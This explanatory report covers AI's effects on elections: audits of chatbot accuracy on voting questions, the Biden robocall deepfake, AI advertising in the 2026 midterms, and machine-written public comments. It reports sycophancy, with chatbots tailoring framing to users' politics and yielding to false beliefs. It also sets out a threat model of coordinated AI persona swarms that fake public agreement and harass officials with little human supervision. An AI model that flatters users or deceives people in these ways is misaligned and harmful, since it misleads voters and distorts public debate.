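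Every model did worse in Spanish. The share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71 to 55 percent overall, from 89 to 82 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and from 61 to 38 percent for Meta's Muse Spark. Most of the extra failures were omissions. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked in Spanish whether people could vote by mail in a particular state, 42 percent of the answers were accurate and complete, 35 percentage points lower than in English. People who struggle with official English have more reason than most to ask a chatbot, so this gap could add to inequality in participation that predates AI.

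The zero in the States United row is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Around 2 February 2026, partway through the second round, Google began to answer many election questions with only a list of links. At least 79 of the 402 responses were such lists, which don't state deadlines or other facts that could be wrong. The two rounds also covered different questions and states, so the first round's 7 or 8 percent and the second round's zero aren't directly comparable. States United put more weight on what the chatbots left out. ChatGPT omitted declared candidates from 88.9 percent of its answers about who was running for governor and mentioned the state's official election website in only 39.4 percent of its answers overall.

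Brennan Center researchers questioned chatbots while posing as people who suspected election fraud. Lawrence Norden, one of the researchers, told Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that the chatbots disputed every conspiracy theory, but half of their responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. Mundo Now's *Voters Turn to AI Ahead of 2026 Elections* (2026) reports rates of 32.5 percent for factual errors and 34.7 percent for citation problems. Norden pointed out that his team had not studied practical questions about how to vote, so the 32.5 percent figure does not measure how often chatbots give wrong deadlines.

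### Why the error rates are so far apart

Much of the spread comes from what the auditors counted as a failure. In Forum AI's earlier study, from May 2026, nearly 36 percent of the election answers contained a factual error, but 90 percent failed once the company also marked answers down for bias or poor choice of sources, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

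Longer answers are also more likely to fail when a single mistake is enough to fail an answer. Suppose 2 percent of a chatbot's factual claims are wrong, independently of one another. An answer with three claims has about a 6 percent chance of containing an error, and one with twenty has about a 33 percent chance. A long rebuttal of a fraud theory could therefore fail more often than a short reply about a registration date, even if the chatbot were equally reliable on both subjects. Length probably isn't the whole explanation, because the chatbots Forum AI tested did worse on voting logistics than on candidates.

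Accuracy also varied by state. In Arizona, no model got more than 70 percent of its answers fully right, probably because up-to-date information was hard to find. In Ohio, the share ranged from 30 to 83 percent, depending mostly on the model. ISD picked its ten states partly because their election rules had recently changed or were in dispute, and its researchers warn against treating the results as a national average.

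IFPG likewise found that accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. On voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If all seven systems answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7 percent. ChatGPT also did much better than Claude in ISD's tests, where 89 percent of GPT-5.5's English answers were fully right, compared with 64 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Answers also tended to be better when the model looked something up. In ISD's data, only a third of the answers without citations were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were.

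Error rates also varied widely between audits in 2024. An audit during the presidential primaries found more than half of all answers inaccurate, including one from Meta's Llama 2 that said Californians could vote by text message, according to CBS News' *AI chatbots are serving up wildly inaccurate election information, new study says*. That October, Heesoo Jang and colleagues collected 107 answers from the free version of ChatGPT on a single day and found nearly 10 percent inaccurate, as she explained in WAMC's *UMass researcher, colleagues tackle AI-produced election misinformation in new study* (2026). Chatbots have very likely improved since then, but comparing overall error rates from different audits is a poor way to show it.

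### Did the auditors test the product that voters use?

Anthropic objected to IFPG's findings about Claude. Part of the testing used an application programming interface (API), which lets software send questions to a model without going through the company's website or app. A spokesperson told NPR that some of Claude's key safeguards may therefore not have been active. IFPG replied that, in a separate internal study, it had found Claude's answers through the API comparable to those on the website.

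The objection is fair in principle. De la Fuente and colleagues list the same limitation, because they tested every model except Meta's through an API, and companies may add instructions, filters and election safeguards to their consumer products. Claude's app, for example, shows a banner that sends people with election questions to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voter information service. The banner doesn't appear in API tests, but it also doesn't correct the chatbot's answer, so a voter who reads a wrong deadline and ignores the banner is no better off.

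Meta made the same complaint about the audit of the 2024 primaries, calling it "meaningless". The researchers answered in Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* that other companies build apps on these APIs, so voters may encounter the models without knowing it. ISD's 2026 results give some reason to doubt that consumer products are much safer. Muse Spark had the lowest accuracy of the six, and ISD's analysts tested it by typing their questions into Meta's own chatbot. The comparison is rough because the method differed. A published test of the same questions through both the API and the consumer product would be better evidence than IFPG's internal test.

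### From a wrong deadline to a lost vote

NPR saw one of Claude's errors in IFPG's data. Asked when the 2026 election in Michigan's 4th congressional district would take place and how to vote in it, Claude gave deadlines for registering online and by mail that were later than the real ones. This error could keep someone from voting only if she was unregistered, believed the answer without checking it, and put off registering until the real deadline had passed. Even then, Michigan would let her register in person at a clerk's office up to and including election day, so she would lose her vote only if she didn't know this, couldn't get there or gave up. In a state without late registration, she would lose it as soon as the deadline passed.

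Some other errors are harder to recover from. In Arizona, officials contact voters whose signature on a mail ballot doesn't match the one on file, and for 2026 these voters had five calendar days after the election to fix the problem. Five of the six models in ISD's test gave the old rule of five business days in at least one answer. A voter relying on the old rule would think the deadline was Tuesday 10 November, two days later than it really was. Muse Spark twice gave the date of the election as 4 November, a day late. All six models also wrongly claimed, in at least one language, that Pennsylvania could reject a mail ballot solely because the voter had misdated the envelope, but this error is harmless because a voter who believes it will just write the date more carefully.

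The number of votes lost to such errors depends mainly on what people do after reading them. Suppose 100,000 unregistered people ask a chatbot how to vote, and 5.9 percent, or 5,900, get an answer that could mislead them. If one in twenty of those fails to vote as a result, 295 votes are lost. The one in twenty is a guess, and audits can't supply the real figure because they grade answers and don't follow voters. Researchers could estimate it better by asking people whose registrations arrived late, or whose provisional ballots officials rejected, where they got their information. The audits, whose figures all predate election day, show that chatbots were giving answers that could lose people their vote, but not how many people lost it.

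### When everyone asks the same few models

It is good if every chatbot gives the same answer about polling hours, but it may not be good if they all give the same answer about what is wrong with the housing market. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues worry that when millions of people rely on a few models with similar post-training, they will meet a narrower range of arguments and of ways to define a problem. Post-training tends to favour uncontroversial answers. A newspaper's rivals can publicly criticise it for framing an issue badly, but chatbot conversations are private, so nobody else sees the framing.

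There is reasonable evidence for parts of this. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite 2024 work by Vishakh Padmakumar and He He, who found less variety of ideas in LLM text than in human writing. They also cite a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues in which people who wrote with an opinionated model moved towards its position. Before the 2025 Dutch parliamentary election, popular chatbots heavily over-recommended two of the 15 parties. Tech Policy Press' *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters* reports that the Dutch data protection authority warned people not to use chatbots for voting advice.

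None of these studies measured whether public debate became narrower. The Dutch result shows that chatbots gave skewed advice, but not that voters followed it. Companies also have a commercial reason to build models that produce more varied ideas, since scientific research depends on them, though Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt that this incentive will affect routine conversations. The effect also depends on what the chatbot replaces, since someone who used to read three newspapers may now encounter fewer arguments, while someone who read none may encounter more.

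Similar models can make the same mistakes. Tyler Black, a voter in Nashville, told NPR that he often checks one chatbot's answers against another's. On the Arizona signature deadline, both chatbots could easily have given him the same outdated rule, and he would have felt reassured. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, thinks checking with a different model is better than asking the same one again, but he hasn't seen evidence that it works.

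### Agreeable answers

A chatbot that adapts to each user could instead leave people further apart, because post-training can make it sycophantic. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that if such a chatbot also remembers earlier conversations, it may make a person's existing beliefs harder to revise. Batista expects a milder version in ballot research, in which the chatbot picks facts that suit a voter's existing leanings, "so you leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world". Johnson, the voter in West Virginia, noticed the sycophancy himself and called ChatGPT "a people pleaser".

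Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite two experiments on how models adapt to users' beliefs. In one, from 2025, a model that had inferred a user's politics kept adjusting its vocabulary and framing even on unrelated questions. In the other, from 2024, models became less accurate when users signalled that they believed something false. By contrast, when Brennan Center researchers posed as believers in election fraud and repeatedly pressed their claims, the chatbots praised their patriotism but still disputed the claims. Models may have become better at resisting plain falsehoods. If so, they would reinforce users' beliefs mainly through selection and emphasis, which is harder to detect.

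Finding out whether chatbots actually harden voters' beliefs would take months of following people who do and don't use them, and a comparison with the friends and media they would otherwise have listened to. Campaign research going back to the 1940s has found that media mostly reinforce what people already think, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concede that fears about online "filter bubbles" turned out to be exaggerated. They also accept that an assistant that knows a user's values could explain opposing arguments in terms the user finds convincing. States United tried to test for personalisation by asking Google questions from an account with a history of reading election-sceptic material, but it asked them all after the switch to lists of links, so there were no written answers to examine.

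### What voters gain

Chatbots did well at rejecting false claims about elections. Besides the Brennan Center's result, de la Fuente and colleagues found that the six models refuted 91 percent of leading questions in English and 89 percent in Spanish, and affirmed the false or misleading claim in only 1 or 2 percent. The main exception was a question about ballot harvesting (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina, which only Grok refuted. Hedging may have been reasonable there, since the state threw out the result of a 2018 congressional race because absentee ballots had been collected illegally.

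New false claims are harder for chatbots to handle because nobody has debunked them yet. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, wrote 30 questions around false stories that China, Iran and Russia had pushed in the previous eight months. The chatbots handled them well, but some search summaries did less well, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). But in late October, Google's search summaries, Gemini and Copilot all repeated a fabricated allegation against a Texas Senate candidate. When AFP asked again after fact-checkers had debunked the story, the tools cited the fact-checks. A voter who asked in the first hours would have got the false story, and close to election day voters may not have time to ask again.

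The case for chatbots is probably strongest in local races, where voters often have few other sources of information. Black used them only for local candidates, and some of the voters NPR interviewed said the collapse of local news had left them few alternatives. But chatbots depend on the same limited information. Research summarised in LSE USAPP's *The 2026 Midterms* (2025) found that generative AI tends to skew its answers towards national politics. Where little else is online, chatbots can end up relying on a candidate's own publicity. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center told NPR that a chatbot's answer "just may reflect who worked hardest to get into it".

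An AI voter guide that drew on Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan election encyclopedia, helped voters in an experiment during the 2024 campaign. Researchers gave the guide to some of 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas, while the others used whatever source they preferred. The guide's users chose candidates closer to their own policy preferences, felt less hostile to the other party and were more likely to say they would vote, according to Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*. How closely people's chosen candidates match their preferences is a useful measure of political knowledge because it shows whether they could apply what they had learned. But the team that built the guide also ran the study, and a general chatbot searching the open web may do worse. Researchers at the University of Chicago were studying whether their own tool, CivicChats, improves people's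 understanding of ballot measures, according to UChicago News' *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?*.

Much less is known about civic engagement. The Stanford study measured intentions rather than turnout. In individual cases, chatbots have helped people do more. Lakshmi Iyer, a volunteer in Pennsylvania, used Claude to build a website where voters can look up the candidates on their ballot and see where they stand. Other people may become less engaged. One voter told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he used to work out his choices from the local paper and now felt "a bit lazy for not doing more". Johnson went through his ballot with ChatGPT instead of a friend or relative. Friends and family are known to influence turnout, so if chatbots replace those conversations, some people could become better informed but less likely to vote. An experiment in which individuals receive a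 voter guide and report their plans would not detect this.

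## Synthetic voices, images and accounts in election campaigns

Chatbots gave voters wrong deadlines by mistake, but campaigns, consultants and foreign governments have also used AI to deceive voters on purpose, with cloned voices, invented video scenes and fake people. A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered recording or image that misrepresents what someone said or did. Such content has become common in election campaigns since 2024, but there is little evidence so far that it has changed many votes or kept many people from voting.

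### The New Hampshire robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of people got a phone call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. It told Democrats that voting in the primary would only help Republicans elect Donald Trump, and that they should "save your vote for the November election". The advice made no sense, since anyone who votes in a primary can also vote in the general election.

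Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script. According to the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) issued by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone services, Kramer emailed the script to an acquaintance, a street magician, on the Saturday morning and had two versions of the recording 76 minutes later. The magician used software from the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs and charged $150. Kramer had the calls display the phone number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who was helping to run a campaign to write in Biden's name on the ballot. A calling company then dialled 9,581 numbers from a list of likely Democratic voters in about an hour.

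Just before the primary, the Nashua Telegraph (2024) reported that New Hampshire's secretary of state, David Scanlan, expected 88,000 Democratic voters, but about 125,000 voted. Of those, 79,000 wrote in Biden. In the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Ep. 2*, a radio interview after the vote, Scanlan said the robocall was voter suppression but that he didn't think it had had a major impact.

He is probably right, but the forecast doesn't prove it, because it was off by 37,000 votes, almost four times the number of calls. If one in ten of the people called had stayed home because of the message, the primary would have lost about 960 votes, less than 1 percent of the total, and nobody would have noticed. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of turnout between people on the call list and similar Democrats whom the company didn't call.

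The FCC fined Kramer $6 million, which was $1,000 for each of 3,000 calls it had verified, doubled because the conduct was so serious. Lingo Telecom, a company that carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. But in June 2025 a state jury acquitted Kramer of 11 counts of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). He had testified that he meant the calls as a warning about AI.

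Three voters and the League of Women Voters, a civic group, also sued Kramer. He never responded, so the court entered a default judgment in November 2025 and ordered him to pay each voter $7,500. Free Speech For People reports that the court also permanently barred him from similar schemes. Kramer has refused to pay either the voters or the FCC, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

None of these rulings shows that the call stopped anyone from voting. The FCC had to establish only that Kramer intended to defraud voters, and the part of the Voting Rights Act at issue in the civil case covers unsuccessful attempts. The *Report and Recommendation* (2025) of the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire notes that all three voters who sued had realised the call wasn't from Biden and had voted anyway.

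### Cheap to make, slow to check

To send the message, Kramer needed a weekend, $150 and the money to pay for the calls. The former party chair got the first call back from a confused voter at about 6:17 p.m., left dinner after ten more, and spent that night and all of the next day correcting the message. The League paid for its own effort to tell voters that voting in January wouldn't stop them from voting in November. The investigation involved the FCC, the state attorney general, the US Department of Justice, a task force of 51 attorneys general and a telephone industry group.

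Checking a fake usually takes more work than making one. A forger only has to produce something plausible, while a checker has to find the original footage or ask the person shown, work out where the file came from, and then reach the people who saw it. AI has made the forger's job much easier and has so far done less for the checker. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most of the chatbots the Brennan Center tested in 2026 couldn't identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) summarises research showing that election officials, who have to do much of the correcting, need more money, expertise and coordination to do it.

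But one good debunking can serve everyone who hears about it. The White House confirmed on the Monday that the Biden call was fake, and national news outlets covered it before the polls opened, so the correction probably reached far more people than the call did. Forgers also have to pay for airtime or phone calls to distribute a fake, or persuade people to share it. Fact-checkers are most disadvantaged when a fake appears in the last hours before voting or spreads through private messages they never see.

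### Wrong instructions, harassment and disbelief

The robocall gave voters a false instruction, which is the most direct way a fake can reduce participation. A human impressionist could have recorded the same message, and callers were faking their numbers before voice cloning existed. But AI made the impression fast and cheap enough for one man to arrange over a weekend.

AI-driven harassment could gradually drive people out of politics. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn that thousands of AI personas could send politicians, journalists or academics tailored abuse that looks like spontaneous public anger. The targets might withdraw from public life before anyone worked out that the anger was fake. This is a projection, but a plausible one, because harassment doesn't need a large audience and only has to reach its target, such as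 a single school board member.

General disbelief is the hardest of these harms to measure. After the robocall, the head of the Center for Election Innovation and Research, a US nonprofit, told Fortune (2024) that people behind such fakes don't need anyone to believe them: "They just need to convince us that there is no truth". A politician taped taking a bribe could then dismiss the tape as a deepfake, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. Voters would be less able to hold him to account, even if no one had ever made a fake of him. In CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*, Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, cites his own research in several countries to support this concern.

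Some doubt is useful, and it protected the three voters who sued Kramer. But people need to doubt selectively. Someone who rejects nine in ten fakes and only one in ten real recordings is well protected. If they rejected nine in ten real recordings too, they could no longer learn anything from recordings. Surveys that measure only whether people trust what they see online can't distinguish these two cases. Schroeder and colleagues expect that people will also dismiss some real users as bots.

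### Simulated agreement

Schroeder and colleagues focus mainly on coordinated AI personas, which they call swarms. Older bot networks mostly repeated the same message from many accounts on a fixed schedule, and platforms caught them by looking for accounts that behaved suspiciously alike. In a swarm, each persona keeps a stable identity and remembers earlier conversations. The personas pursue a shared goal but vary their tone and content, adapt as people respond, work across several platforms and need little human supervision.

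To simulate public agreement, a swarm would first map online communities and what each believes. It would then place personas in many of them, including communities that normally disagree. Each persona would make the same point in its community's style, and other personas would like and repeat it. A real user would see support from seemingly unconnected people, including some from the other side, and might conclude that most people agreed. Schroeder and colleagues argue that what peers seem to think changes people's opinions more than evidence does.

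Fake accounts can make one person's opinion look like independent agreement, which is much stronger evidence. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each person who judges it is right 60 percent of the time. If ten people independently say it is true, the odds that it is true rise to about 58 to 1 (1.5 multiplied by itself ten times). If one such person controls all ten accounts, the odds are only 1.5 to 1. If that person would have said the same thing whatever the facts, the accounts provide no evidence and the odds stay even. A reader who mistakes the accounts for ten separate people is still reasonable to trust them, because ten such people who agreed would deserve that trust.

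Only parts of the AI swarm scenario that Schroeder and colleagues describe have happened. They point to deepfakes in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the US, to laboratory experiments in which LLMs changed people's firmly held beliefs, and to simple bots that already fake popularity. They don't cite any political campaign that used a swarm with all the features they describe, and they call the harms to democracy "conditional claims" that depend partly on how platforms recommend and moderate content. Their more extreme outcomes, such as swarms undermining trust in courts and electoral commissions until the public accepts a postponed election, are speculative because they depend on several uncertain steps.

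They suggest that swarms could run millions of small experiments, keep the messages that work best and even learn how to suppress votes, but these experiments would need real people to respond. An operator would need roughly 160,000 views of each post to be reasonably sure of detecting a difference between click rates of 1 percent and 1.1 percent. Large differences take far fewer views, but accounts that struggle to find an audience would learn slowly. The tests would also measure clicks rather than turnout, which is known only after the election, when it is too late to adjust the message. The persuasion experiments found that effects on opinion and on action can be unrelated.

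Defences against swarms could themselves reduce participation. Real activists also post in sudden, coordinated bursts, so an overly sensitive detector would flag protest movements. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that requiring everyone to prove they are human would shut out people without identity documents and endanger dissidents who rely on anonymity. A blanket ban on automated accounts could also block AI tools that openly help people take part.

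### What influence operations have reached

Before generative AI, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake American accounts on Twitter during the 2016 US election. In a study cited by Schroeder and colleagues, researchers found that one percent of users saw 70 percent of the agency's content, and they detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that the cost and slowness of human labour limited this operation, and that AI could remove those limits. The operations reported in 2026 suggest that finding an audience is still difficult.

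CNA summarises reports on online influence operations linked to China and Russia. The analysis firm Graphika studied three China-linked groups of accounts on X before the midterms and found that most of the attention to them came from within their own circles. In early October, the Russian state-backed operation Doppelgänger aimed more than 150,000 posts at the US, Israel and the coming French elections. It used more than 50 fake accounts and over 1,000 bots to boost them. These figures measure the operation's output, and most of the posts may have had hardly any human readers.

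The third operation, linked to Iran, got around the problem by placing articles in real news outlets, which already had audiences. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that the operators had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write under their names, and had placed almost 100 articles in small and medium-sized outlets around the world since July 2025. Ahmed quotes Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, as saying that the copy seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. But most of the articles were about relations between the US and Iran rather than the midterms, and their publication does not show that they changed any votes.

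Human readership may also understate the reach of some operations. Schroeder and colleagues describe a pro-Kremlin network known as Pravda, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. They think the articles are mainly meant to be collected as training data for LLMs, so that chatbots will later repeat the network's stories. That would give the network a much larger audience than its own sites have. The chatbots' good results in the NPR and NewsGuard tests are somewhat reassuring.

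### The case that the danger is overblown

The widespread damage that AI was expected to cause in the 2024 US election didn't occur. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) describes earlier predictions of a "first AI election", in which deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud could flood US voters.

Sceptics explain this partly by demand. People who want false stories about the other party could already find more than they had time to read, so producing more with AI adds little, and people who don't want such stories mostly ignore them. The concentrated audience of the 2016 Russian operation fits this account. Saifuddin Ahmed told CNA that most small operations probably fail to reach real voters, though they can do better if an influencer or politician shares their content.

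A politician with a large following can also mislead voters effectively without AI, by saying something untrue, editing a genuine clip or quoting an opponent out of context. Schroeder and colleagues take the AI threat seriously, but they write that domestic political elites are often among the most prolific sources of misleading information. If a voter would have heard the same false claim in a speech, an AI-generated picture of it has less effect than it seems to. Voters' choices are also hard to change, and the opposing campaign can use the same tools.

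These are good arguments against the prediction that fakes would swing national elections, but they are weaker against harms that don't depend on demand for the content. A robocall reaches people who never asked for it, an abusive message can do harm with only one reader, and a voter who gets the wrong polling date may have no competing information. The 2024 election cycle was also a limited test, at least for advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, found only about $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the whole cycle.

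### The 2026 midterms

AI advertising reached a far larger scale in the 2026 midterms. In early September, the Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) counted at least 164 advertisements made or enhanced with AI. By the last weekend before the vote, the count was close to 300, and more than $187 million had been spent on the advertisements. Over 90 percent of the money supported Republicans, according to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). One advertisement invented a scene in which Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, laughed at cards reading "Celebrate 9/11". Another depicted James Talarico, a Texas Democrat, defacing a Bible with a crayon. Both men won, in an election that the Democrats won by a landslide.

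Judging by campaign spending, a great many voters were probably exposed to AI advertising, but spending figures don't show who took notice of it. Ryan Leverenz, a programmer near Dallas, told KPBS that he remembered thinking "this is so clearly fake" but couldn't recall any details of the advertisements.

The evidence on whether viewers believe AI advertisements is mixed. Many of the scenes were too absurd for anyone to take as real, such as a Trojan horse full of Democrats in bronze armour. Others were realistic, and only 27 percent of the 220 AI advertisements counted by 11 October carried a disclaimer, according to IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026). The article also mentions research suggesting that many viewers can't tell fakes from real footage. But an advertisement may work without fooling anyone. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, said that AI is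 useful for illustrating a campaign's existing message, for example by showing an opponent dancing with someone unpopular. Viewers can know that the dance never happened and still associate the opponent with that person.

A survey by a research centre at the University of California San Diego found that about 61 percent of Americans were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the election. The share was 66 percent among Republicans and 58 percent among Democrats, even though most of the AI advertising supported Republicans. The survey measured worry about deepfakes, which may come as much from news coverage as from seeing them. It doesn't show that trust in elections fell, or that deepfakes reduced it. Schroeder and colleagues point out that some operators may even want their fakes exposed, because exposure also spreads doubt. Journalists and AI companies still need to report such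 operations, but they can limit this effect by saying how few people an operation reached.

The strategists who spoke to KPBS judged that AI advertisements hadn't been decisive. The results are compatible with that informed opinion, but also with a modest effect in either direction, since a swing of half a point would be hard to detect in a landslide. The Democrats did about as well as the polls had predicted, but this is weak evidence either way, because the advertisements had been running for months and the polls would already have reflected any effect. AI advertising could even have lost Republicans votes, if viewers found it manipulative.

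CNA reports that foreign activity didn't surge around election day as expected and that there was no sign of hacked voting systems or altered counts. Some operations may not be known yet, and the election teams that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta set up after the US government cut back its own in 2025 may partly explain the calm. Saifuddin Ahmed thinks it is too early to say whether the safeguards worked, partly because researchers depend on social media companies for data.

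None of these assessments measured whether synthetic content raised or lowered turnout. Campaigns could test this by showing an AI-made advertisement in randomly chosen areas and using official records to compare turnout there with turnout elsewhere. Nobody can ethically run the same experiment with false voting instructions, so researchers would have to wait for another case like Kramer's and ask investigators for the call list.

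## Machine-written submissions to public bodies

An AI-made advertisement must move thousands of voters to matter in an election, but a regulator may hear from only a handful of people before it decides. A few thousand emails can therefore greatly change its view of what the public wants. Since 2025, officials in California and North Carolina have questioned large numbers of emails sent through platforms that advertise AI, and British experts have warned of the same problem in planning. In the best-documented case, it is still unclear how many of the named senders had agreed to take part and whether AI wrote any of the emails.

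### What officials learn from a comment

In a public consultation, an agency publishes a proposal, takes written comments for a set period and then decides. US federal agencies usually allow 30 to 60 days and must respond to significant points, and a court can overturn a rule if they don't. The process isn't formally a vote, so one comment that finds a mistake in the agency's cost estimate should count for more than a thousand that only object. Letters to an elected representative work more like a poll. Staff typically sort them by topic and position, send a standard reply and tell the representative how many arrived on each side.

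Laws that require public bodies to hear from the public usually set no limit on the number of submissions. *SB 1159* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a California bill on AI comments, lists some of the state's rules. State agencies must accept written statements on proposed regulations, local councils must let the public speak at regular meetings, and agencies have ten days to tell people whether they will release requested records.

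The effort of writing showed officials who cared, as in the bus letters example, and kept the number of letters down to what staff could read. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, told Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* that AI could cut that effort to zero and asked, in that case, "how do I know what really matters to the public anymore?" But effort was never a reliable limit on numbers. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that after the 2020 US election, activists needed no advanced AI to send local offices so many records requests that Maricopa County, Arizona, had to take staff away from running elections.

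### Fake comments before ChatGPT

In 2017 the FCC received more than 22 million comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. In *Fake Comments* (2021), the New York attorney general's office concluded that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Broadband companies had paid $4.2 million for a campaign that produced 8.5 million comments against the rules, or about 50 cents per comment. Its contractors were supposed to recruit real people with offers such as gift cards, but mostly copied or invented their consent. A 19-year-old student used software and made-up names to submit 7.7 million comments supporting the rules. The FCC repealed the rules, as its majority had planned all along, so the episode is better evidence that comments are easy to forge than that forged comments influence decisions.

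Many of the net neutrality comments were easy to spot because they repeated the same text or swapped synonyms into a template. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* (2019) showed that a language model could avoid these patterns. Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on comments from past consultations about Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Over four days he submitted 1,001 generated comments on Idaho's plan to require some recipients to work. They made up 55 percent of the 1,810 comments the government received. People who tried to tell his comments from human ones did no better than chance. Weiss then told the agency what he had done and withdrew the comments.

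In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails on six issues to some 7,000 US state legislators, choosing at random whether each one was written by GPT-3 or a person. *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023) reports that the reply rate was less than two percentage points lower for the AI's emails. Because replying takes an office little effort, this result shows that AI letters passed as constituents' mail, but not that they changed anyone's vote. Current models are far more capable than GPT-3 and have probably closed the gap.

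### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. On 6 June 2025, its board voted 7 to 5 to reject two proposed rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters to encourage a switch to electric heat pumps. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths. The board usually receives five or fewer comments on an agenda item. It received more than 20,000 opposing these rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026).

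Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had organised the emails. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility, and he wouldn't tell the newspaper who had paid for the campaign. He used CiviClick, a company that calls itself an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people from its database. If so, one in 25 of them would have had to agree to send a message, which is a good response rate but possible without forgery.

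The district's staff had reason to suspect the comments. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that several messages under different names had come from a single CiviClick address, and that one thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule his own agency had drafted. Staff wrote to 172 of the people named on the comments. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a message and three knew nothing about it.

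Three denials are enough to show that something went wrong, but they are weak evidence about the other 20,000. Even if the five people who replied had been a random sample, the true share who knew nothing could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. The sample wasn't random, because 167 people didn't answer, and someone who finds that a stranger has used her name may be especially keen to reply. Clevinger suggested that the three had forgotten. The district rightly said it couldn't draw a conclusion. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026) nevertheless treated the whole batch as fake.

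No one has established that AI wrote the emails. After the newspaper published its investigation, Clevinger said that CiviClick had not used AI to write letters in this campaign, though clients were using the feature in others. When asked how the company had produced the comments, he cited confidentiality agreements. A Sierra Club campaigner told Takemura that he didn't believe the denial. Four months later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still described the comments as apparently AI-generated, and the case became one of the main arguments for a law on AI.

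Insiders at the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. Klink agreed that they had made "a massive difference", but he said so in a sponsored article, where he had reason to boast. The board had other grounds for caution. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* mentions that a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue over any penalties on gas appliances, and that an appeals court had struck down Berkeley's gas ban in 2023. Almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, by Klink's count. About 250 people joined the meeting in person or online, and many of the opponents among them were worried about cost. The margin was two votes, so the emails or any of these other factors could have tipped the result.

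Similar complaints have come from elsewhere. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a business group campaigned against air-quality rules using Speak4, a platform that advertises custom AI letters. Ten people told the San Francisco Chronicle they had not written the letters sent in their names, and the group denied using AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026). In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails sent through CiviClick in support of a gas pipeline, and the supposed senders didn't know what the commissioners were talking about. In Vacaville, California, the vice mayor said AI-generated records requests were delaying the city's answers to residents. The comment campaigns all drew complaints that people's names were used without their knowledge, which also happened in the net neutrality campaigns, without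 LLMs.

### Ten times as many comments

Suppose an office can read 100 comments a day and has 20 working days before it must decide. Normally 2,000 comments arrive and staff read them all. This time a campaign adds 18,000, and reading all 20,000 would take 200 working days. The table shows how many of the 2,000 ordinary comments staff would still read, depending on how the office responds. The error and drop-out rates behind it are invented to illustrate the kind of choice the office faces.

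| Response | Ordinary comments read, out of 2,000 | Who is most likely to lose their voice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore all comments | 0 | Everyone without a lobbyist |
| Read 2,000 at random | About 200 | People who alone know an important fact |
| Use a strict AI filter | 1,700 | People whose writing looks like AI text |
| Check identities (campaign mostly forged) | 1,600 | People without documents or with a reason to stay anonymous |
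| Check identities (campaign honest) | About 200 | The same people, and most other ordinary commenters |

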